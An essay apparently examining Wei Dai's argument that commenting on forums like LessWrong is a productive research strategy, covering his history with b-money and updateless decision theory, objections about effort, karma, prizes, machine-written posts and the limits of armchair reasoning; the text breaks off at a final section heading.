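# Wei Dai's argument for forum participation as a research strategy

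## Wei Dai's record on mailing lists and forums

In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), a post on the public forum LessWrong, Wei Dai argues that a researcher can do productive work mostly by commenting on what other people write. Dai, who works independently on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend), recommends this to others, "at least to try".

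Dai calls the method forum participation, or FP. It consists mostly of commenting, plus writing a post when a new idea turns up. He claims that FP can help individuals do better research, and he treats whether forums are a good way for a research community to communicate as a separate question. His first evidence is his own career. He writes that his best ideas came from six mailing lists and forums, but that he still felt embarrassed to tell people that an "independent researcher" spends most of his time commenting.

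### How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. Users publish posts, often as long as essays, and discuss them in threaded comments that stay public. LessWrong's guide for new users recommends reading for a while before joining in, and says the comments are often worth reading too.

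Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. A user's votes count for more as their total karma grows. According to the table that jimrandomh and others maintain on the site, an ordinary vote counts for one point from a newcomer and two from someone with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote, made with a longer click, counts for one point from a newcomer, six from someone with 1,000 karma, and a maximum of 16 from someone with 500,000. Established contributors have much more influence than newcomers over what other people see.

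The team behind LessWrong opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for more technical discussion. Only approved members can post there directly. AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* explains that everything members post there also appears on LessWrong, that members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum, and that each site keeps its own karma. Membership is small and grows slowly, though AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* says that in August 2021 the administrators made it easier for outsiders to submit material. Anything a person would raise with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop is welcome. One of the usual ways to become a member is to write LessWrong comments that existing members promote.

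### From cypherpunks to LessWrong

Dai told much of his own story in a November 2025 LessWrong post, *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*. He moved to the United States at ten, knowing no English. As a first-year computer science student, he read Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and began to worry about an eventual AI takeover, but he thought he wasn't clever or hardworking enough to work on the core of that problem. He chose applied cryptography instead, hoping to help indirectly by making networks more secure. After receiving a conference peer review he considered nonsensical, he stayed away from academic research. A software product then earned him enough to stop paid work in his late twenties, and he took up independent research as a hobby.

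By then he had been on mailing lists for years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads he started from August 1994 on cypherpunks, a list about protecting privacy with cryptography. His topics included time stamping, anonymous communication and reputation, and he also announced versions of Crypto++, his free library of cryptographic code, there. In September 1997 he began posting to extropians, a list for people who hoped to extend human capacities through technology. His first thread there was a probability puzzle about copying people. In January 1998 he announced his own list on extropians, called everything-list, about the idea that all possible universes exist.

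From 2002 to 2008 he also started threads on SL4, a list about superhuman AI where Yudkowsky was active. In 2004, SL4 carried what Dai believes was the first argument for pausing AI development because of the technical difficulty of making AI safe. He has written on LessWrong since April 2009. The Alignment Forum is the newest of the six venues, and Dai credits no particular idea to it in the 2019 post.

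The timeline's compiler mainly counted threads that Dai started, and warns that substantive replies in other people's threads are probably missing. Dai recommends writing such replies, so the gap makes his claim harder to test. The dates show where he participated and what interested him, but not how much he commented or which comments contributed to which ideas. Answering those questions requires looking at individual cases.

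### b-money

The best known of them is b-money, a design for digital money with no bank or government behind it. Dai announced it to the cypherpunks mailing list on 26 November 1998, in a message mainly about repairs to PipeNet, his protocol for anonymous communication. The message survives as *Wei Dai's original b-money announcement alongside PipeNet 1.1*. Wider discussion began after the cryptographer Adam Back forwarded the full text to the list on 5 December.

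Dai's *b-money* starts from Tim May's "crypto-anarchy", a community in which violence is impossible because nobody can trace the members to a name or a place. Such a community would still need money and enforceable contracts, which governments normally provide. In Dai's first protocol, every participant keeps a record of how much money each pseudonym owns. Anyone can create money by broadcasting the solution to a previously unsolved computational problem, provided the solution has no other use and others can easily tell how much computing it took. If the cheapest way to solve it takes 100 hours of computing, and those hours cost as much as three standard baskets of goods, everyone credits the solver with three units. To pay someone, the owner broadcasts a signed message, and everyone adjusts the two balances unless the payer is short of funds. The parties to a contract lock up the maximum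 penalty each might owe and name an arbitrator.

Dai called this version impractical because it needs an anonymous broadcast channel that is synchronous and that nobody can jam. In the second version, a smaller group of servers keeps the accounts. They put down deposits against misconduct and publish their records for others to check. The account keepers must still agree on what a computation costs, which is hard because computing technology improves quickly and partly in secret. In an appendix, Dai suggests instead fixing the amount of new money for each period and letting an auction determine the cost of creating it.

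Ten years later, on 22 August 2008, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, emailed Dai to ask what year b-money had appeared, guessing 2006. Nakamoto explained that Back had noticed the similarity and pointed out Dai's page. Dai replied with a link to the 1998 cypherpunks message. The exchange is in *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails*. Nakamoto later listed b-money as the first reference in *Bitcoin*.

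The citation is weaker evidence for Dai's argument than it looks, because it shows that Dai had a similar idea first but not that b-money led to Bitcoin. Nakamoto already had a draft to show by the time of that first letter. Dai has written that, as he understands it, Nakamoto reinvented the idea before reading b-money, which leaves his own connection with Bitcoin "quite limited". Bitcoin also solved a problem that b-money had left open. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who had followed Dai's work for years, thought that getting a scattered network to agree on one global record was arguably the harder part, and that a currency resembling b-money was a use for it.

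The lists contributed more to b-money before Dai wrote it than afterwards. In the three years before the announcement, he started cypherpunks threads on anonymous cash, transaction costs in anonymous markets, anonymous credit and a "payment mix", and the proposal addresses a question that May's vision had raised. By Dai's account, cypherpunks found the proposal interesting but put little effort into developing it, and neither did he. When the author Dominic Frisby later asked him why on LessWrong (*All of frizzers's Comments + Replies*), Dai answered that the design was incomplete and that he had grown somewhat disillusioned with crypto-anarchy by the time he finished writing it up.

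### Updateless decision theory

Dai gives updateless decision theory (UDT) as his example of an idea that grew out of other people's partial ideas, and the surviving messages about it are much more informative. A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Under the usual rules, an agent first updates, meaning it revises its probabilities based on what it has observed, and then takes the action with the best expected result. An agent following UDT skips the update and chooses the response to its observation that would work out best across all the situations it considered possible beforehand, including those the observation has since ruled out.

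A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this result knows it won't receive the prize, so it keeps its money. A UDT agent compares the average results of paying and refusing across both outcomes. Paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it pays. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents following the two most common decision theories refuse when the time comes to pay, even though they would have endorsed paying if asked in advance.

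Dai was trying to make sense of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. Such reasoning needs a "reference class", the set of observers among whom a person should count as a random member, and nobody had a satisfactory way to choose it. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, posted to everything-list, Dai (2001) proposed doing without such reasoning. He imagined an oracle, a machine built to answer questions in the service of some goal. The oracle finds every instance of itself, in all possible worlds, that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would follow if all the instances gave that answer, and then it gives the answer with the best consequences. Dai suggested that people can choose in the same way, without asking which instance they are.

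The physicist Jacques Mallah objected within two days that if the goal concerns anyone's welfare, the oracle still has to know how to identify and weigh conscious thoughts, so part of the old problem remains. Dai replied that an agent may care about any property of the whole structure of computation, and that no such goal is unreasonable in itself. This reply replaces a question about what to expect with one about what to value. Years later, a LessWrong user complained that UDT hides the anthropic problem in this way.

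In 2007 Dai argued against an anthropic theory that Issawiki's *UDASSA* credits him with first proposing on everything-list. Under one half of the theory, the absolute self-selection assumption, people should reason as if their present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, imagined a prisoner whom a mad scientist has uploaded into a computer. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die and will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner guesses correctly whether it shows zero. If it does show zero, the scientist makes 90 identical copies of the prisoner before the guess, all of whom must give the same answer. Across the ten possible rolls there are 100 prisoners, and 91 of them are in the world where the die shows zero, so the assumption gives zero a probability of 0.91. Dai would still guess "not zero", because the family then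 gets support in nine worlds out of ten.

Finney replied that if the copies were allowed to diverge, the 91 percent figure would be very convincing, yet people would still ignore it when choosing. He took this as a sign that the thought experiment was flawed, but Dai saw it as support for his own position, because if people end up ignoring the number, they can do without it.

In a reply under his 2025 post, Dai explained that he had noticed a problem with his early version of the theory, which would cooperate with a copy of itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Conventional wisdom held that betrayal was the rational choice, so he added complications to make the theory betray. On LessWrong he picked up from Yudkowsky the hint that cooperation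 could be rational after all. He also saw that his old idea fitted the counterfactual mugging problem, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai could then drop the complications.

On 13 August 2009 Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, published the result, which he presented as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and a few of his own. The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It cares about a list of programs, each of them a possible description of the universe, some of which run S inside them. Write E for a full set of histories of those programs, U(E) for how much the agent values them, and P_Y(E) for the probability that they come about if S answers X with Y. The agent then returns

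Y* = argmax_Y Σ_E P_Y(E) · U(E).

This formula does not revise the probabilities when X arrives. Dai left two large problems open: how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it cannot work out, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Six months later he posted a correction to the theory.

Dai has said that the forums mattered to his work on UDT. In a 2017 discussion under his post about peer review, another user argued that many people do research only if they get status in return, but made an exception for Dai, saying he had come up with UDT alone. Dai replied that UDT was unlikely to have arisen without extropians, everything-list and LessWrong, "for reasons of both motivation and feedback/collaboration", and admitted that status was a significant motive for him too. Because he was turning down a compliment, his remark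 is more credible than most accounts people give of their own success. The messages also support his point about feedback, since they include objections he had to answer, and the later reply names the two people whose ideas removed his mistake.

### What one career can show

In his 2025 post, Dai tries to explain why he did better than he had expected. He finds it most plausible that he succeeded because he habitually doubted his own ideas, which he thinks he learned to do in cryptography, and because he was free from the pressures of an employer or a university. He does not rule out luck. He mentions forums in this explanation only as another possible source of distortion, because people play status games there. He also recalls being "intellectually almost completely alone" for years on b-money and on the ideas that preceded UDT, with Finney the most attentive of a few exceptions. This is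 compatible with the 2017 remark, since a theory may need feedback from only a few good correspondents. But Dai's career is consistent with explanations based on self-doubt, independence, luck or forums, and his own emphasis has changed with the question he was asking.

Dai's career is also a selected example. People discuss his habits because his ideas turned out well, and nobody has counted the people who posted to the same lists for as many years without producing a successful idea. It is also unknown what Dai would have produced if he had taken a university post in 1998. The closest comparison is his more conventional work, which includes two Microsoft patents and VMAC, a message authentication method he published with Ted Krovetz in 2007. That work addressed technical problems in cryptography, where Dai says he struggled to compete on mathematical skill, so the difference in results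 could easily come mostly from the subject rather than the method.

UDT is therefore the strongest evidence in the record, because we can see particular exchanges changing the idea. It shows that forum participation can produce original theory in a field where progress comes from argument, at least for someone with a cryptographer's training and no need of a salary. We can't tell from one success how often this happens, even among people like that.

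## Dai's case that commenting makes better researchers

*Forum participation as a research strategy* makes a claim about individual researchers, not about how a field should communicate, so the relevant comparison is between a researcher who comments a lot and the same researcher spending those hours another way.

Dai calls commenting "productive", but he never compares its output per hour with that of writing papers or studying alone. If forum participation is efficient, that is because it takes him little effort and brings several benefits at once. He doesn't limit the advice to AI alignment, although most of his examples come from that field.

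### Six benefits

Commenting "feels more like play than work" to Dai, so he rarely suffers from akrasia, the failure to do what one thinks one should. Full posts take him more effort, and he admits he sometimes comments when he perhaps ought to be writing a post.

Commenting also helps Dai notice what he doesn't know. Someone who reads a post to question it soon notices when it assumes background they lack, which a passive reader can miss. Wanting to avoid asking a "stupid" question then gives them a strong reason to learn it. One person who replied to Dai had started a machine learning blog that same day for similar reasons. Studying alone had been boring, and knowing that a reader might correct a mistake forced the new blogger to check that each claim made sense.

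The third benefit is keeping up with other people's work. Dai had not been following Stuart Armstrong's research on counterfactual oracles until a contest on the subject caught his attention. A counterfactual oracle is a proposed AI system that only answers questions and is rewarded only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody can read the answer, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating its readers. Dai wanted to take part in the contest, so he caught up on the latest posts and found the topic more interesting than he had expected.

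Dai says he fairly often thinks of an argument in reply to one post, sees that it applies more widely, and later expands it into a post of his own.

He also gets new ideas from following many threads at once. Sometimes partial ideas from several people fit together, as they did in UDT. At other times he applies one person's idea to a different subject. In his "human safety problem", he considers whether people have the faults that researchers look for in AI systems, such as bad judgement in unfamiliar conditions. "Philosophy as high complexity class" likens philosophical questions to the computational problems that take the most computing to solve.

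Finally, commenting gives researchers practice in communicating. They learn what their colleagues already know and believe, which makes it easier to explain new ideas to them later.

All six mechanisms are plausible, but several don't need a forum. Anyone who has to respond to a text, as a referee or a teacher does, will notice gaps in their knowledge and keep up with the field. A forum also lets one person follow many threads and get replies from authors. Those two features matter most for new ideas, where Dai's evidence is uneven. Old messages document the origin of UDT, but we have only his word for the origins of the other two ideas.

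### Four recommendations

Dai recommends commenting more, and asks anyone who can't overcome the obstacles to tell the forum's administrators what they are. He also recommends practising, since good comments may become easier to write. He suggests thinking of commenting as something one does for oneself, because some people see it mainly as a service to others. He thinks organisations should perhaps encourage and support researchers who adopt forum participation as their main strategy.

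In the discussion below the post, Dai agreed that this advice would not suit everyone, and added that a researcher could get some of the benefits by commenting a little more than before. This modest version is much easier to defend, because a few extra comments a week only have to be more useful than whatever the researcher would otherwise have done with that hour or two, not more useful than their main work.

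### How much effort commenting takes

Dai thought the claim about effort was the part of his post least likely to generalise, and he wrote that he could be "an extreme outlier". He had reason to suspect this, because the vast majority of the many alignment researchers at a recent retreat he attended didn't post or comment on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or did so much less than he would have liked. He had no chance to ask them why, so he guessed at the reasons in an earlier post, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019). His list includes harsh criticism, downvotes, missing or slow replies, the feeling of losing a debate when the other person gets more upvotes, and the extra effort of writing rather than talking. He later added the risk of leaving a public record of being wrong.

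Several people answered with their own reasons, and time came up repeatedly. One thought that talking in person added more value per minute. Quick, unpolished comments might narrow the gap, but this person expected them to contain frequent errors, some of them important. Listeners excuse such errors in a short conversation, but readers might think less of the author. Another felt that readers expected comments to be very clear and judged posts against the site's best-known writers. A third checked obsessively for responses after posting, and sometimes stayed silent to avoid this.

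Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was the only one to estimate how much commenting slows discussion. He and a user called TurnTrout had been discussing impact measures, which penalise an AI system for having large effects on the world, when they moved from public comments to private messages. Shah estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have in comments. He credited this mainly to the immediate replies, and somewhat to privacy and the small text box, which let him state a view without justifying it and then explain only the points on which they disagreed.

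Shah's estimate covers a single exchange, which he offered as an extreme example. It also measures how quickly two people came to understand each other, which is not quite what Dai values. Some of the benefits Dai describes come from the slow work of writing out a justification, which exposes gaps in one's knowledge. Another participant in the thread made a similar case for writing, saying that in conversation it is very easy to be convincing, even to oneself, while confused. Still, Shah's estimate shows why a researcher who can message the right person directly might see public comments as a slow substitute. Shah also stayed away because few people on the two forums shared his approach to AI safety.

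The fear of looking foolish both supports and weakens Dai's argument. It pushes readers to learn more before commenting, as the later post argues, but it also helps explain why people don't comment at all, the subject of the earlier one. Dai had noticed that people differ in how sensitive they are to such pressures. He wrote that any pressure strong enough to keep out bad comments from thick-skinned people will also keep out some good comments from everyone else. So the second benefit on his list probably depends on temperament almost as much as the first.

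One commenter, who finds that discussing a technical subject face to face takes more time and energy than writing about it, suggested that the forums mostly attract people with the same preference. On this account, the missing researchers are those who don't like to sit alone and write out their thoughts. If that is right, testimonials from regular users are weak support for the claim that commenting takes little effort. A reader did tell Dai that commenting took "very little will power" and that most people would probably agree, but people who find commenting unpleasant were less likely to be there to disagree.

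Other evidence also suggests that Dai is unusual. In 2006 *Nature* put 71 papers up for open comment over four months. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Problems With Calling Comments Post-Publication Peer Review* (2012), 33 of them received no comments, and the comments on the others were scant and unhelpful. The comparison is imperfect, because the trial asked scientists to help assess other people's manuscripts and gave them little in return, whereas Dai tells researchers to comment for their own benefit. The trial also didn't test whether practice makes commenting easier. But it is evidence against the hope that experts will start commenting once they have a place to do it.

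Commenting takes little effort and feels like play, so researchers may do it instead of more valuable work. John Maxwell, a LessWrong user who broadly favoured forum participation, called it a "guilty pleasure" in his reply to Dai. He didn't necessarily endorse it as the most valuable use of his time, but he considered it a relatively useful way to goof off. He also agreed with a friend that online discussion needs an "anchor of scholarship", such as textbooks and structured notes. Commenting can distract Dai too, who said he sometimes comments when he should be writing a post.

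### Conversation in an office

One reader objected that talking to colleagues in an office provides many of the benefits on Dai's list, the main exception being practice in written communication. The reader thought this explained why remote researchers benefit so much more from forum participation than others do.

Dai answered that a forum lets one person follow and combine ideas from many more lines of research than an office does. The reader doubted this. By the reader's rough count, there were 30 to 150 researchers at places such as OpenAI and the research institutes MIRI and FHI, which seemed broadly comparable to the number of active researchers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Those at the workplaces studied a wide range of subjects, and workshops and job changes spread ideas further. The reader thought many of them would avoid a forum because they would find too little of value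 for the amount they had to read.

Dai replied that he got more for his time from forums than from the workshops he had attended, partly because people are more willing to talk about half-baked ideas in private. He could also skip anything online that didn't interest him, whereas showing a lack of interest in person can hurt people's feelings and count against him socially. He still went to workshops occasionally, to meet people and hear opinions they wouldn't share online.

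The point about skipping holds for readers, but less well for authors. Shah thought it fairly likely that he would get nothing useful from criticism by people who held certain views he rejected, such as a focus on exact precision, but he knew he would feel obliged to reply. Dai encouraged him not to feel that way, and Shah answered that this was hard in practice. Another participant said it was hard because bystanders may assume, if an author doesn't respond, that there is no good response.

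Dai's preference for text is also partly personal. On his Alignment Forum profile, he explains that he likes written discussion because it puts less pressure on him to think and respond quickly. He adds that shying away from live conversation now seems to have "a large cost" for him, and he invites people to practise voice chats with him.

The objection holds for researchers who have good colleagues nearby. Dai largely accepted this when he wrote that people in an office might do best with some of each. The case for commenting is much stronger for someone in his own position, with no office and few people to talk to, because the alternative to a forum was often no discussion at all.

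### Paying people to comment

Dai knew of no organisation that explicitly supported researchers in spending much of their time on comments. He suggested that if forum participation really is productive, some organisations should support it with money, status or both.

In the comments on Dai's *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017), one commenter suggested that a funder such as Open Philanthropy could run a mailing list for AI safety academics and use the discussions to decide who gets grants. Another, apparently Dai, replied that online discussions probably work as well as they do partly because "there's no money riding on them". If grants depended on the list, people might start to politicise it.

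The two positions are compatible up to a point. A funder could pay a good commenter a salary for several years, so that no single comment would be worth much money. But Dai wants to reward "effective" participation, so somebody has to decide what is effective, and the simplest measure is karma. Another comment in the 2017 thread, again apparently Dai's, describes a similar problem in universities, where it is hard to reward a publication for the good it does and easy to count papers and citations. Karma is just as easy to count, and commenters who depended on it for their income would have a strong reason to write what voters like. One researcher who replied to the disincentives post thought karma was already distorting their motivation and taste in research, and warned that a prize-driven environment could erode the community's spirit of cooperation and sharing.

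When Dai wrote, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was giving monthly prizes on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. For December 2019 it paid $750, $500 and $250 for the three best posts and $50 for each winning comment. Five judges voted on the posts, while Aaron Gertler alone chose the comments, subject to a veto by the others. CEA meant the prize as an incentive, but cared more about showing users examples of excellent work.

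Someone who won a comment prize every month would have made $600 a year, too little to support a researcher, so the prize was a mark of approval. But the sums were large enough to matter. One of the judges, who posts as Larks, withdrew his own post from the December contest because a win might look like a conflict of interest. He called this a tough decision because he had found the prize "quite motivating" the year before. His case gives some support to both Dai's recommendation and the 2017 warning, since a modest reward encouraged a contributor but also created a fairness problem that unpaid discussion doesn't have.

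### Machine-written submissions

In the disincentives post, Dai also asked whether LessWrong was preparing for AI services that people could hire to post on forums and change readers' beliefs. He expected that even crude versions could greatly degrade public discussion.

In 2025, LessWrong's moderators described a somewhat different problem. Many newcomers sincerely believed they had discovered an emerging mind while talking to a chatbot, and they submitted accounts that looked machine-written. One moderator first estimated 10 to 20 such users a day, but a colleague's figures suggested an average of about eight, up from less than one. By early 2026 there were fewer of these, but the first moderator was seeing more plausible reports of machine learning experiments, and the team sometimes disagreed about whether a submission was legitimate. Dai wrote in 2017 that on forums "it doesn't take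 a lot of effort to detect cranks", but that is no longer so clear, at least for the people who screen new submissions.

LessWrong adopted its first policy on text from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in March 2025. It barred first-time writers from using any such text. Established users could use an LLM as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words.

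A year later, LessWrong acknowledged that the policy had amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on others. Under the replacement, authors must put any text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block, but they may still use LLMs for research and light editing without a label. The site now automatically rejects posts that score too high on its LLM detector, even from established users. LessWrong's reason is that readers want to engage with the thinking behind the words. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, it doesn't help to learn that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't that confident.

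Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule treated very different uses alike. He often dictates a rough draft, has an LLM turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. To him, a label on the whole post would look like a warning to ignore it. The moderators replied that the posts he had in mind were fine and would not have triggered the detector. They were less willing to let authors judge for themselves, because they had seen even users with high karma misjudge how fully they endorsed machine-edited text. The EA Forum had similar trouble with self-reporting. Some users disclosed AI help that didn't need disclosing, while others passed off low-effort generated posts as substantially edited, so the forum began to label posts automatically with a detection tool (EA Forum, 2026).

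LLMs have made comments easier to produce, but they do little for the kind of participation Dai recommends, because most of its benefits come from working out what to write. A researcher who leaves that to an LLM saves effort but doesn't discover the gap in their knowledge or develop the argument. Other people's generated text also makes participation harder for those who write for themselves. On LessWrong, this mainly affects newcomers, because administrators review a new user's first contributions before they appear, and seeing many machine-written submissions gives them more reason to be suspicious. Regular commenters skip that review, so Dai's advice to comment more is now easier for them to follow than it is for newcomers.

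## Whether discussion can establish what is true

A researcher who comments a lot may have more ideas and still not know which of them are right. In the top reply to Dai's post, a commenter who appears to be Shah, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, broadly agrees with Dai but raises this objection. In many fields, the commenter writes, ideas are common and nobody knows which ones matter, so the most useful contribution is to take one idea and show that it is viable and important. That often takes far more time working alone than people spend on a comment or a post.

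### Debating a question and measuring the answer

The critic uses "armchair reasoning" to mean any reasoning that gathers no new data, such as solving a hard problem about algorithms. This kind of reasoning makes better use of evidence people already have, and forums suit it well. But many hours of work can often produce much better evidence, enough to more or less settle the question. The critic gives the example of a city's population, which people on a forum could debate or somebody could measure by taking a census. Another example is a proposal to give a machine learning model a certain inductive bias, a built-in assumption that should help it learn faster. Researchers can argue about how much the bias would help, or they can train a model with it and measure the effect.

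The critic accepts a role for theory, because nobody can test every idea and researchers need some way of predicting which ones will be good. The disagreement is about what should make researchers confident in an idea afterwards. The critic thinks this should usually be data. A theorem could also justify confidence, but the critic thinks interesting hypotheses rarely have one.

This objection is strongest when people debate a question they could test. UDT addresses questions that tests can't settle. Collecting data can't show whether an agent ought to pay in counterfactual mugging, and training a model to pay wouldn't show that paying is rational. The objection therefore has little force in the area of Dai's best-documented success, which is a reason not to generalise from that success to machine learning.

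### Many critics or two reviewers

Another reader answered that a forum might sort good ideas from bad by itself, if it works as an efficient "marketplace of ideas" where people criticize each other's proposals and the strongest survive. The reader compared alignment to software security, where flaws often come from a designer's blind spots. Several critics who think in different terms can find problems that one person would miss. If so, surviving their criticism is evidence for an idea. How strong that evidence is depends on whether competent critics took part and how much they differed from one another.

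Dai had defended open discussion as a filter in his 2017 post on peer review. On LessWrong he could judge articles in his own specialty directly, and for the rest he looked at votes and comments to decide what deserved attention. Every specialist sees all the unfiltered work in the field, so only one has to notice a promising piece and point it out to the others. Comments are also public, so people who make careless ones damage their reputations.

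An academic in the discussion thought Dai had badly underestimated the effort of filtering out cranks, which this person said was so great that academics just gave up. The academic had stopped doing it on LessWrong as well. Dai conceded that it might be too much for someone whose livelihood depends on academic work. He suggested that busy academics look only at posts with many upvotes or with positive comments from people they trust. That would save time but lose part of the advantage he had claimed, because these specialists would no longer see the unfiltered work.

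Another commenter had published an article in which two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. The commenter said the same two people might have ignored the article if it had simply gone online, but the journal made them search for flaws with a questionnaire and write a couple of pages each. Many papers in *Nature*'s open trial received no comments, which suggests that this worry is justified. A forum has many potential critics, but none of them is obliged to review a post, so a lack of comments is poor evidence that the post is sound.

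Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* describes conventional review venues struggling to cope with a surge of submissions. One journal, TMLR, now limits how many papers an author can submit each year. Raffel asks how venues should change now that a mediocre paper may take almost no human effort. LessWrong's moderators have the same problem with machine-written posts, so the ease of generating text doesn't clearly favour forums or journals.

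### Choosing a hypothesis before the test

The critic and the defender of forums then argued about HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), in which a researcher collects the data first and then picks a hypothesis to explain them. Many hypotheses usually fit the data, so it is unclear why the chosen one should be right. The defender was puzzled about why the same data should count for more if the designer of an experiment wrote the hypothesis down first, since the experiment runs the same code whichever hypothesis the designer has in mind.

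The critic replied with a small model. Suppose there are 2^N possible hypotheses, and each possible result of an experiment fits N of them. Alice runs the experiment and then picks a hypothesis that fits the result. With no other information, her chance of being right is 1/N. Bob picks a hypothesis before the experiment, and the result fits it. A random guess had only an N/2^N chance of fitting, so his success suggests that he wasn't guessing at random.

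Some made-up numbers show how much depends on Bob. With N = 10 there are 1,024 hypotheses, and each result fits ten of them. Alice is right one time in ten. A random guess made beforehand survives the test about 1% of the time. Now suppose Bob's judgement is good enough to pick the true hypothesis 20% of the time. The true hypothesis always survives, and a false one survives with probability 9/1,023, so the chance that a surviving guess of his is right is

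0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 9/1,023) ≈ 0.97.

If Bob guesses at random, 1/1,024 replaces 0.2 and 1,023/1,024 replaces 0.8. The answer is then 10%, the same as Alice's.

Choosing early therefore does nothing on its own. The experiment multiplies the odds that Bob's hypothesis is true by about 114 whether he is shrewd or guessing, but the shrewd Bob starts from much better odds. Testing is most useful when good reasoning chose the hypothesis, so forums can still play an important role in helping researchers choose hypotheses, even if the critic is right about evidence. If discussion improved a researcher's chance of guessing correctly from one in 1,024 to one in 20, a guess that passed the test would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 5% without the test.

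The defender's solution was similar. In probability theory it makes no difference whether prior knowledge or data comes first, so Alice could do as well as Bob by applying the same judgement to the ten hypotheses that fit. But hindsight bias makes this hard, because once she has seen the result, she can't easily tell what she would have believed without it. Registering a hypothesis in advance helps researchers avoid this bias. The defender concluded that a hypothesis is suspect if it is supported only by armchair reasoning or only by data from a single experiment. The critic broadly agreed.

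They still differed on how far to trust a good reasoner. The defender asked whether Bob could choose his hypothesis afterwards if he were known to be excellent. The critic would give him only a little more attention and would still want an experiment, because good judgement on one question doesn't imply good judgement on another. The critic wasn't confident of this. The defender also noted that the model has no noise. In a real experiment, a false hypothesis can pass by luck, which would lower Bob's 97%.

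Neither data nor good judgement helps much if nobody has thought of the true hypothesis, as another of the critic's examples shows. A player bets on coin flips, winning $2 for each correct call and losing $1 for each wrong one. The player assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and expects to learn it and make money. In fact the opponent controls how the coin lands and makes the player lose every time. The player becomes nearly certain that the coin is fair and keeps losing a dollar a round while expecting to profit from the next one.

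The critic meant this as a technical point about updating probabilities, but it is also a good argument for discussion. More flips won't help the player, but a bystander might help by asking whether the opponent controls the coin. The defender had made a related point about Einstein, who presumably had the same data as other physicists and contributed a simple hypothesis that explained them. The critic agreed that finding the hypothesis was most of the work in the case of relativity, but considered it an exception.

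### Karma as a measure of progress

One reader asked Dai how he knew he was making progress. Someone who publishes a paper can say what it added to a field, but that is harder when the main contribution is forum posts. Dai answered that karma and replies show what other people think of a contribution. He added that they might like it because of groupthink, but that academic peer review carries the same risk, and one has to keep the uncertainty in mind.

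Shah has been less comfortable with karma. In *rohinmshah s shortform*, he warned that there was a "non-trivial probability" that he would find significant problems in the reasoning of any particular high-karma post, and he listed examples from the EA Forum and LessWrong. He thought somebody else would probably have made his points in the weakest of the EA Forum cases if he hadn't, but he didn't think so of the stronger ones. If he was right, many readers had upvoted those posts without anyone exposing the errors, which an efficient marketplace of ideas should prevent.

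He had also complained in the thread on disincentives that the Alignment Forum favoured a cluster of attitudes he called "viewpoint X". People who hold it focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which assign a value to every outcome. They want each idea to connect to a full solution through logical steps, and they prefer precision to methods that tolerate errors. They also have a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. Shah mainly disagreed with the emphasis on precision and explicit utility functions, and found the rest reasonable in moderation.

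His evidence came partly from votes on *Value Learning*, a three-chapter series he had put together. The third chapter gave the view he wanted to get across, and he had created the first two to help people with viewpoint X see why someone might hold that view. Readers upvoted the third chapter less. He also looked through the latest 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum and, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, classed them all as viewpoint X. Another researcher went through the forum's member list and thought the forum represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field.

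Shah's complaint is a serious problem for Dai's answer if it is even roughly correct. When researchers with other views stay away, karma measures what the remaining researchers like. The argument for having many critics is also weaker, because people who share an assumption seldom attack it. Shah could be wrong, though, since readers may just have found the third chapter weaker, and he said he hadn't precisely defined the category he was sorting posts into.

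A 2017 comment, apparently by Dai, contains a partial remedy: every institution has bad incentives, so perhaps the best we can hope for is that they have different ones and don't all share the same blind spots. For an individual, this means showing an idea to more than one kind of audience, which helps but still only collects opinions. In his exchange with Shah, Dai called it "scary" that almost nobody had a good idea how their current work connected to a full solution to AI safety, and Shah agreed. Without such a connection, researchers had nothing firmer to check opinions against.

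Maxwell's friend, called Romeo in the thread, wanted the "anchor of scholarship" for a similar reason. Without it, and without longer conversations, online activity can take on a "veneer of productivity" that harms real productivity and mental health. Maxwell added that a large audience makes mistakes more harmful because bad information spreads further. In his view, someone who only comments is probably "a clueless person spreading cluelessness", while someone who only studies never shares what they learn. Scholarship does give commenters a check that votes don't, because someone who knows the literature can tell whether anyone has tried an idea and what happened.

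### Whether alignment is short of ideas

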